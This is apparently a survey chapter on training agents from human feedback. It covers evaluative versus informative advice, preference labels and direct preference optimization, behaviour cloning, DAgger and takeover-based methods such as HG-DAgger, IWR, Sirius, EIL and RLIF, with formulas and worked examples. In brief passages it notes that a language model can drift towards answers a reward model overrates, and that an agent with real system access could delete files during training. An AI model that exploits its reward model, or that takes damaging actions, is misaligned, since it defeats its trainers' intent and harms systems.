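Telling an agent what to do next may be easier than judging what it has just done. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Ten people approved or disapproved of the car's last action (*evaluative* advice), and ten others told it to accelerate left or right (*informative* advice). The people who suggested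 actions were right almost twice as often and gave advice on more than twice as many steps.

Delay is a likely reason. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so a suggestion that arrives one step late is probably still correct. But an untrained agent chooses nearly at random, so a late judgement is often applied to a different action from the one the person meant. People also gave approval 66 per cent of the time, which fits earlier findings that they prefer praising to criticizing.

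This experiment measured the quality of the advice, not how fast the agents learned. Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with simulated teachers, in which suggestions helped the agent more than verdicts in most cases. Suggestions had an advantage there because naming one of eight actions gives the agent up to three bits of information, while a verdict gives it one. A takeover has the same advantage, because the person supplies an action.

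*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison under a single protocol. The team simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. For each kind, they fitted a reward model to 10,000 items and trained agents on it, in ten environments that included three driving tasks. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two group-based kinds generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than the group-based kinds when the team added errors to the feedback.

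These results do not show which kind of feedback makes the best use of a person's time. Each kind had the same number of items, regardless of how much effort a person would need to produce them, and a program that knew the true reward generated them all. A driving instructor would probably struggle to give accurate scores to thousands of groups of situations, and Metz and colleagues accept that collecting such descriptions from real people would be difficult. They also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. In one environment, agents came close to expert level with a reward that matched the true one badly.

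Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give a mathematical reason why the best kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. Suppose the true reward is $w_1$ times progress plus $w_2$ times comfort, and the learner has to find the two weights. If a person prefers a drive with 2 units less progress and 3 units more comfort, then

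$$-2w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 0$$

Each comparison gives one inequality of this kind and rules out the weights that violate it. If a perfect driver gives a demonstration, each action chosen was at least as good as every alternative at that step. A demonstration with 20 steps and four possible actions at each therefore gives 60 inequalities, though many will overlap.

With five items of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most. With unlimited items, comparisons narrowed them down the most, because they can rank two bad drives. Demonstrations from a perfect driver never show whether hitting a kerb is worse than hitting a cyclist. The analysis assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

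One of the team's experiments, set in a grid world with pools of lava, bears directly on takeovers. A simulated teacher could either press a stop button or compare two random runs, and the agent learned more from the stop button. The teacher stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, as a person would, whereas two random runs seldom differed in whether they touched it. How useful a comparison is depends heavily on which clips the computer picks.

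Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use earlier demonstrations to choose which comparisons a person should judge. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. Their program detects which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered poorly. The person then compares movements that differ in those aspects, with an explanation of what to look at. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward.

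### Judging cannot prevent an accident

A person who compares clips sees a crash only after it has happened. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to using preference learning alone in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, because an agent training this way in the real world would still get into unsafe states. There is no reason to expect it to crash less often than an agent trained on a hand-written reward function.

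For some tasks, though, a person can't take over. Nobody could finish the one-legged robot's backflip by hand, but the robot learned it from an hour of human choices between clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues add that constant supervision is usually too demanding for people. Intervention also matters less in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time.

Their own method, DROPJ, is meant for cases where no good simulator exists. It learns one from recordings of past trips. A person drives in this simulator for a few minutes, free to crash, then compares clips from those drives and gives a reason for each choice. If they reject a clip as unsafe, the label can count as a full preference of 1, whereas an ordinary preference counts as 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.75 pulls the gap between the two clips' scores towards ln 3, or about 1.1 points. A label of 1 pushes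 the gap wider without limit, so unsafe clips end up with much lower scores.

In a racing game with obstacles, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that preferences led to better driving than other kinds of feedback given in the same learned simulator. The stated reasons made the car safer but sometimes reduced its performance. The method moves dangerous practice from the real world into the simulator, but somebody still has to record the original trips. If these contain no skids, the simulator is unlikely to predict one correctly.

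*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives preference labels from people's active control of a robot, by turning their corrections into pairs of better and worse behaviour.

### How language models combine the signals

Preference labels have been used most in training language models, where a bad answer usually harms nobody because only the labeller reads it. Developers start with a model trained to predict text, then use several kinds of feedback in turn, though the order and mixture vary.

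Demonstrations usually come first. People or other AI models write good answers to a range of requests, and training raises the probability that the model will produce them. To collect preference labels, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person, or much more cheaply another AI model, picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula works as before, with whole answers in place of clips. Reinforcement learning then raises the predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that learned from demonstrations. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, a problem the Atari agents also had when their reward model was fixed.

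A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization*, does without a separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer y by how much more likely training has made it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Here π is the current model, π_start is the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π_start. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer 1 and halved that of answer 2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 per cent, that people will prefer answer 1. Training adjusts the language model itself until such predictions fit the labels.

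For mathematics and programming, developers add the automatic checks described in the previous section. Each pass or fail result also carries at most one bit, but a developer can collect millions of results. Demonstrations help the model pass often enough to learn from these checks. Preference labels remain useful for qualities that no program can check reliably, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful.

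A language model can make mistakes safely during training only if all it does is write text. Many language models now also run commands and use websites. If one of them can reach real systems during training, it can delete a file before anyone has compared two recordings of its behaviour, and the judgement then comes too late to prevent the damage.

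## Copying the human: demonstrations and corrected actions

Unlike preference labels, demonstrations and takeovers supply an action, and the simplest way for a program to use an action is to copy it. Copying needs no reward function and no trial and error, so developers of robots and language models tend to start with it.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

*Behaviour cloning* treats driving as a prediction problem. The program takes a log of states and human actions, and adjusts the policy until it predicts the action from the state. If the policy outputs probabilities, training maximizes

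$$\sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

over all the logged pairs. If the policy outputs a single number, such as a steering angle, training usually minimizes the squared difference $(\pi(s)-a)^2$. When the instructor steered 10 degrees left and the policy says 4, the loss is 36, and training moves the output towards 10.

The log contains only the states the instructor reached. A policy that steers a little differently reaches slightly different states, predicts less well there, and drifts further. This mismatch between the states in the training data and those the learner reaches is called *covariate shift*.

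In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) found that cloned policies struggled to recover from mistakes in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering on a floating track that karts could fall off. More laps of demonstration did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and did little to show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles.

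### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states along the instructor's route, and each wrong action carries a penalty of 1 point. If the car always returned to the route immediately, the expected total penalty over a drive of T steps would be εT. With an ε of 1 per cent and a drive of 100 steps, that is 1 point.

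Now suppose that the car never recovers. After its first mistake it is in unfamiliar states and gets every later step wrong too. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, and a mistake at step t spoils that step and all the remaining ones. Over the whole drive, the expected cost is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

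With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 50.5 points. That is an overestimate, because a car can make its first mistake only once. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the true figure is about 37 points, compared with 1 point for the car that recovers.

The bound that Ross and colleagues quote is simpler and looser. The chance of leaving the route is at most εT and the damage is at most T, so the extra cost is at most εT². In this example that comes to 100 points, which is what a car would lose by getting every step wrong. How the bound grows with T is more informative than its value. With ε = 0.001, the car that never recovers loses 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the cost. The cost of cloning does grow this fast in some problems, although on most roads a car can get back to its route.

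### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to ask the teacher about the states the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Record the teacher and train a first policy by cloning.
2. Let the current policy drive, and log the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action they would have taken in each of those states.
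4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a test.

In the early rounds, the teacher can also share control with the learner. At each step, the computer then carries out the teacher's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise.

The guarantee depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the policy drives the first few steps and the teacher drives the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds at most u, and only when its action differs from the teacher's. After T such extensions the policy is driving the whole way, so its expected total cost J satisfies

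$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If the teacher can repair any mistake while losing only 3 points, a learner with a 1 per cent error rate loses at most 3 extra points over 100 steps.

This ε is harder to keep small than the one in the cloning bound, because it measures disagreement with the teacher in the states that the policy itself reaches. One policy has to imitate the teacher well both on the normal route and in the odd situations that earlier policies got into. Mistakes also have to be recoverable, because if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than cloning's. The training method must be *no-regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The teacher's average share of the driving has to shrink to zero, and the number of rounds has to grow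 roughly in proportion to uT.

In Super Tux Kart, DAgger ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labelled images per lap. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. With an earlier method, which mixes old and new policies at random, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, with 5,000 examples per round, DAgger covered about 3,000 units of a stage 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The distance was similar whether the teacher stopped playing after the first round (2,980) or halved its share of the play each round (3,030), but a slower handover delayed learning.

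### Why people struggle to label every state

The Mario teacher was a program, so it could easily answer 100,000 questions, but step 3 is a lot of work for a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that receives 20 commands a second. A 30-second run produces 600 states, and a person would have to work out the exact movement the arm should have made in each one.

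The person could instead hold a steering wheel while the learner drives and let the computer log what they do. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why this gives poor labels. People steer by feeling how the car responds. If the computer never carries out their actions, they get no such feedback. If it carries out a random share, β, the car seems to respond late and people tend to overcorrect, much as pilots can when they make an aircraft oscillate. Raising β gives the person more control and makes training safer, but brings the method closer to plain cloning.

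### HG-DAgger: store only the takeovers

In HG-DAgger, the H and G stand for human-gated: the person decides when to take over and when to hand back, and has full control in between. The computer stores only the person's actions during takeovers. It adds them to the original demonstrations and trains the next policy by cloning:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{demonstrations and takeovers}} \text{loss}\bigl(\pi(s),\,a\bigr)$$

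It discards the agent's own actions, which later researchers criticized as a waste of information.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with a parked car roughly every 30 metres. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from 10,000 human labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's rates of collisions and road departures fell faster per label and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner gained control, which fits the explanation about delayed response. But under the team's schedule, the person still had 44 per cent of the control in the last round, so the DAgger they tested was quite different from the version with the guarantee.

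They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over about a kilometre each, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, while the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle. The HG-DAgger policy neither left the road nor hit an obstacle in the same number of samples. The team considers these figures only indicative because the tests used just five obstacle layouts.

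HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the computer records how much they disagree when the person steps in. The threshold is the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. The finished policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it.

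### Intervention Weighted Regression: keep the agent's data, but balance it

Driving leaves a lot of room for error. Pushing a pod into a coffee machine does not, and Mandlekar and colleagues call such moments *bottlenecks*. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and hand back after it. If the program trains only on those few seconds, the agent may change how it behaves everywhere else and start making new mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), therefore also trains the policy to repeat its own earlier actions:

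$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\,\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other steps}}\,\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2$$

Each training batch takes half its steps from the agent and half from the person. If the log holds 900 agent steps and 100 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as each agent step.

The team tested IWR on two simulated tasks, with people controlling the arm remotely by moving a smartphone. One operator taught the robot to thread a rod through a ring, and three taught it to use the coffee machine. Each operator gave 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of takeovers, which roughly doubled the number of human-controlled steps. For comparison, the operators also doubled the data by giving more ordinary demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

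| Training data and method | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Twice the demonstration data | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| Takeovers, HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Takeovers and agent's data, unbalanced | 74.7 | – |
| Takeovers and agent's data, IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

On the threading task, takeovers were better than the same quantity of demonstrations only when the team also kept the agent's data and balanced it. The coffee machine results suggest the same, though the spread between runs was 8 to 10 percentage points. To check whether IWR had simply collected better data, the team trained each method on the other's coffee machine dataset. HG-DAgger reached 71.6 per cent on IWR's data, and IWR reached 85.6 per cent on HG-DAgger's, so most of the difference came from the loss function.

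All of these scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result among several saved versions of a policy. The comparison also equalizes only the number of human-controlled steps. An operator who takes over also has to watch the rest of the run, so takeovers used more human attention than the table shows.

### Sirius: drop the seconds before a takeover

IWR has an obvious flaw, which is that it teaches the agent to repeat whatever it was doing just before the person stepped in. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, fixed this in a system called Sirius. They sort every step into one of four classes: demonstration, takeover, normal robot action, and the 15 robot actions before a takeover. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. If P(c) is the share of the data in class c and P*(c) the share they want,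 each step in that class gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P^{*}(c)}{P(c)}$$

in the cloning loss. They set P* to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps before them, and leave the share of demonstrations as it was. Normal robot actions make up the rest.

Suppose the data consists of 20 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent takeovers, 5 per cent steps before a takeover and 65 per cent normal robot actions. Takeovers should make up 50 per cent of the weighted data, so each takeover step gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Demonstration steps get a weight of 1, which keeps their share at 20 per cent, and steps before a takeover get 0. Normal robot actions make up the remaining 30 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.

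The team tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. One operator per task gave 30 to 80 demonstrations and then did three rounds of takeovers with the same budget as in the IWR study. Success rates were 8 per cent higher than those of earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on the real robot. The real-robot figure is much less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials. In simulation, performance peaked when takeovers made up half of the weighted data, and removing any class's special weight made the policy worse.

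Liu and colleagues also report that the system needed half as many training passes to reach 90 per cent success when they kept only 500 runs in memory and discarded those with the fewest takeovers. This saves computing time, but the operator has to supply as many takeovers as before.

An operator would notice how often the robot still needs help. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects its own failures. Over two rounds of retraining, the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more human control at the start, so it had more room to reduce it.

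### When plain cloning is enough

The case for all these methods begins with the εT² bound, and later work has weakened it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations cloning needs as the task gets longer. Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, then after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

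$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where J now stands for expected reward. The length T does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 8.5 per cent of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

Cloning adds up the logarithms of the action probabilities over a run, which gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so training fits complete runs. This limits the chance, p, that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run. The loss is then at most pR, however badly things go after the departure. The older argument instead multiplies the error rate at a single step by the damage that could follow. As in the earlier example, a policy with a 1 per cent error rate still makes a mistake in 63 per cent of 100-step drives. Foster and colleagues show that enough demonstrations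 of long drives reduce that 63 per cent, and that longer drives don't require more demonstrations.

This result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural network policies do. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. When the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. The experiments mostly agree with the theory. A simulated walker and an Atari agent did no worse as runs got longer, but an agent that had to close nested brackets did worse, because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

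Under the same conditions, they also prove that no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem. On some problems, every learner has an error of at least a constant times T/n, even if it can query the expert in any state it visits.

The bound counts complete demonstrations, so it doesn't account for the human time each one takes. A run ten times as long takes a person ten times as long to drive. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each labelled state instead. By that measure, interaction provably beats cloning in some cases, and combining recorded demonstrations with live queries can beat either alone.

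### Continuous actions

A policy can exactly match an expert's choice between left and right, but not a steering angle to every decimal place. With steering angles, it will almost certainly depart from the expert somewhere in the run, so the argument about whole runs no longer helps. The outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, an error of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

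Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. They construct two such systems, each with its own expert. The controls that stabilize one system destabilize the other, and the demonstrations do not show which one the learner is in. Applying no control would be safe but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates well therefore destabilizes one of the two systems, and its error grows exponentially with the length of the task. In their simulation of such a system, even random controls eventually did better than the learned policies.

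The proof applies to any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy without state-dependent randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or was a *diffusion policy*, a generative model that can represent several ways of acting. Plain cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on chunking and deliberately varied data. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

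This describes the worst case, and the walker that Foster and colleagues trained had continuous actions but did not have this problem. For robots, whether a long task needs corrections therefore depends on how the robot responds to small errors.

### Where interaction provably helps

Interaction has a clear advantage when copying the expert's behaviour is harder than performing as well as the expert. For example, an instructor might choose between two equally good lanes by some complicated habit. A cloner has to learn that habit, whereas a learner that can ask for help on its own route only has to learn that both lanes are fine. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which DAgger needs a few runs, while the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows without limit as the expert's first move gets more complicated.

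Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own runs. It works whenever the learner can represent the expert's action values, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy. They prove that no method can do this from recordings alone without stronger assumptions. The number of queries required for their guarantee grows with the fifth power of T, so the theorem is not useful for estimating how many queries are needed in practice. In their experiments, OVI beat cloning and DAgger with ten rounds of queries, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

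Careless teachers are the other case, and probably the more relevant one for human instructors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that the expert slips with probability η at each step, and that the learner should match what the expert would achieve without slips. The number of demonstrations that any offline method needs then grows like

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\eta}\right)^{T}$$

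If the expert slips on 5 per cent of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 169 contains no slip, and only about one 200-step demonstration in 28,500. If the learner instead asks the same expert what to do in states from its own runs, the number of runs needed grows only with the square of the run length T, because a slip in one answer no longer changes the states that follow.

These proofs assume an expert who gives the correct action for states the learner reaches on its own runs, as in DAgger. In a takeover, the person provides actions only after taking the controls, so the states leading up to that moment have no expert actions. The guarantees therefore don't carry over to HG-DAgger, IWR or Sirius, whose support comes from experiments with one to three operators per task.

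### Expert corrections for language-model agents

A language model that fixes software or uses websites faces the same problem as the kart. One bad command early on can leave it in a situation that none of its training examples covered. Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared trained agents' runs with those of an expert model and found that covariate shift got steadily worse as a run went on. In their method, the student model starts the task, and the expert takes over partway and finishes it. This resembles a human takeover in which control is never handed back, but no person has to watch because the expert is also a model.

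*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The student and teacher share the turns in each run, and the student then trains on the teacher's answers. The students, small by current standards at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, improved consistently on software tasks held out from training. *LLM4Cov* (2026) traces the same idea to earlier work on web agents, which stressed training on the states the student reaches.

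Sriraman and colleagues also tested their theory on language models. In one task, a teacher whose steps were corrupted 20 per cent of the time taught the student to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. In the other, the student learned to solve school mathematics problems from a teacher set to answer very erratically. In both tasks, querying the teacher on the student's own attempts clearly beat cloning. With a reliable teacher, the two approaches did about equally well, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts.

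The objections to DAgger mostly don't apply when the teacher is a model. A model can label every turn of every run without needing to feel the car respond, and its labels take only computing time. Human-gated methods exist because people are bad at this kind of labelling. But replacing the person removes the human judgement about when the agent is heading towards failure.

### The teacher's ceiling

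Every bound in this section compares the learner with the expert, so even a perfect result means only that the learner does as well as the expert. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* lists this as a limitation of its own methods.

Copying can remove a teacher's occasional faults, but not the consistent ones. If an instructor brakes too late once in 20 times, an agent that copies the usual behaviour can end up better than the recordings, which is what Sriraman and colleagues aim for. But an agent whose instructor always brakes late will learn to brake late, because every demonstration and correction shows late braking.

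## What the timing of a takeover tells the learner

People often notice a mistake before they know the best way to correct it, so the agent can learn something from when they take over that it can't learn from how they drive. For example, an instructor who always brakes too late can still see that the agent is approaching a junction too fast. The agent can also learn from periods without a takeover. If an instructor lets the car drive for a minute without touching the controls, its driving was presumably acceptable, even where the instructor would have done something different.

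HG-DAgger learns only from the actions people perform while in control (*explicit feedback*). Sirius also uses the timing of takeovers (*implicit feedback*) to decide which of the agent's own steps are worth copying. Other methods train the agent directly on the approval or disapproval that the timing implies.

### Sorting a run into good and bad steps

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume that the instructor regards a region of state-action pairs as *good enough*. While the agent stays within this region, the instructor does nothing. As soon as it leaves, the instructor takes over, steers back into the region and returns control. The agent's main aim is to stay inside, which is easier than matching the instructor everywhere because many ways of driving are acceptable.

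After each run, their method (EIL for short) sorts the steps into three categories, which can overlap:

- *Good enough* steps are those the agent took without interruption, except for the last few before a takeover.
- *Bad* steps are those last few, since the trouble began before the person stepped in. The first few steps under human control can also count as bad if the car was still in danger.
- *Intervention* steps are all those under human control. The agent should copy the actions.

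The agent learns a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The score is a cost, so the agent picks the action with the lowest one. Unlike the action values in Q-learning, it does not estimate a future total, because there is no reward to add up. It only has to meet three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{good enough:}\quad & Q(s,a)\le B\\
\text{bad:}\quad & Q(s,a)> B\\
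\text{intervention:}\quad & Q(s,a)< Q(s,a')\ \text{for every other action } a'
\end{aligned}
$$

Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size, using what researchers call *hinge losses*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{good}} &= \max(0,\;Q(s,a)-B)\\
\ell_{\text{bad}} &= \max(0,\;B-Q(s,a))\\
\ell_{\text{copy}} &= \sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'))
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two make up the implicit loss and the third is the explicit loss. The total is $\ell_{\text{good}}+\ell_{\text{bad}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{copy}}$, where λ sets the weight of the explicit loss.

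Suppose the agent drives towards a parked van for seven steps, and the instructor then takes over for three. The program counts the agent's last two steps as bad, and uses B = 0 and λ = 1. The scores below are invented.

| Step | Driver | Category | Scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Good enough | chosen action −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent | Good enough | chosen action −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Agent | Good enough | chosen action 0.4 | 0.4 |
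| 4 | Agent | Good enough | chosen action −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | Agent | Good enough | chosen action −0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | Agent | Bad | chosen action −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | Agent | Bad | chosen action 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | Human steers left | Intervention | left 0.6, straight 0.1, right 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Human steers left | Intervention | left −0.2, straight 0.3, right 0.7 | 0 |
| 10 | Human goes straight | Intervention | left −0.1, straight −0.5, right 0.2 | 0 |

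The total loss is 1.2. Training lowers the score at step 3, where it was too high for how the agent was driving, and raises it at step 6, where it was too low given the danger. At step 8, training lowers the score for "left" and raises the score for "straight". HG-DAgger would learn only from steps 8 to 10. If step 8 also counted as bad, "left" would have to score above 0 and still be the lowest of the three. That would mean every available action there is poor and the agent should avoid the situation.

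As written, these losses are zero for a function that gives every action a score of exactly B, even though such a function cannot choose between actions. A small loss implies good driving only if the conditions include a safety margin or something else excludes this solution.

### What the guarantee covers

EIL works in rounds and keeps all the earlier data, as DAgger does. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a policy whose expected loss, measured on the states it reaches itself, is at most

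$$\text{loss of the best single Q in hindsight} + \text{average regret}$$

The average regret is how much worse per round the learner did than that best Q, and it shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The proof is that the best round can't be worse than the average round, and the average is at most this sum. The proof requires the losses to be convex in the learner's parameters, which is true if Q is a weighted sum of features but not if it is a neural network.

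Three corollaries follow from applying the result to the implicit part of the loss, the explicit part, or both. The guarantee holds for the implicit part alone, so in principle an agent can learn from nothing more than an emergency stop button. For the explicit part alone, which is what HG-DAgger minimizes, the guarantee is that the agent will copy recoveries well, but there is no limit on how often the agent will need them. With both parts, the guarantee covers the combined loss.

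An agent that learns only from recoveries may never correct the mistake that made them necessary. For example, an agent chooses left or right at a first junction, and left leads to a second junction where the instructor always takes over and demonstrates the way out. An agent that copies this demonstration perfectly has no explicit loss, yet it can keep turning left at the first junction forever because the instructor never acted there. The implicit loss penalizes the left turn because it leads to a takeover.

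### Whether implicit feedback made learning faster

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, both simulated and real. At each step, the car chose among 64 short paths, scoring each by a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and how sharply the path bends. EIL treated the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The team chose 15 because the car planned that far ahead.

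In simulation, EIL reached a lower error than HG-DAgger, DAgger and cloning for the same number of environment steps and for the same number of expert samples, both in a straight hallway and at a sharp corner. EIL without its implicit loss is the same as HG-DAgger, so the difference between the two measures what the timing contributed. But the simulation favored EIL, because the expert scored paths with the same features as the learner and took over whenever a score crossed a fixed threshold, exactly as EIL assumes.

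The result was different with a real car and a human expert. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently took a right turn without a collision, and how it drove after 24 runs of 70 steps.

| Method | Steps under human control | Environment steps | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
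| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger needed half as many environment steps as EIL and 28 per cent fewer steps under human control. Since the expert has to watch every step, it also needed half as much of the expert's attention. But EIL's steering was 38 per cent less jerky. Most of HG-DAgger's training data came from emergency corrections, so the car learned to weave, whereas EIL also learned from the long smooth stretches where the expert did not intervene.

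Whether implicit feedback speeds up convergence therefore depends on the standard the agent has to reach. With implicit feedback, the real car took longer to learn to drive without collisions, but it might have reached a standard that included smoothness sooner, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment also covers only one corner, and the table gives one figure per method with no spread between repeated trials.

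Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues concluded from these numbers in the 2020 conference version, *Learning from Interventions*, that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. The 2021 version describes a "clear performance boost" from implicit feedback, but the earlier wording fits the data better. Both versions also say that the expert's actions, the explicit feedback, can speed up convergence.

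### Experts who help too much, too little or inconsistently

With a simulated expert, Spencer and colleagues could test different styles of teaching by varying the threshold at which it took over. They compared the agents after 200 steps and found that a moderate threshold produced the best results. An expert that stepped in at the slightest fault used up more expert samples and kept the agent out of varied situations it could have learned from. One that hardly ever stepped in gave the agent neither corrections nor demonstrations.

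The 2021 version also includes a racing-game test with an inconsistent expert, a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar situations. As a result, it sometimes took over in a good state and failed to take over in a bad one. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then stopped improving at a level set by the expert's inconsistency. On the real car, the team had told the human expert to be as consistent as possible.

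### A takeover as a negative reward

EIL needs a setting for how many steps to blame for a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to assign the blame instead. The only reward is −1 for the agent's last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. An off-policy algorithm then learns from all the recorded steps, including those under human control.

The discount factor γ determines how much a takeover lowers the value of earlier actions. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads straight to a takeover has a value of −1, one three steps earlier on the same path has a value of −0.73, and one ten steps earlier has a value of −0.35. If a different action at any of these points avoids the takeover, its value is closer to zero and the agent learns to prefer it.

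An agent that learns to minimize takeovers can outperform its teacher. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver will brake just as late, but one that minimizes takeovers learns to slow down earlier, which the driver never demonstrated.

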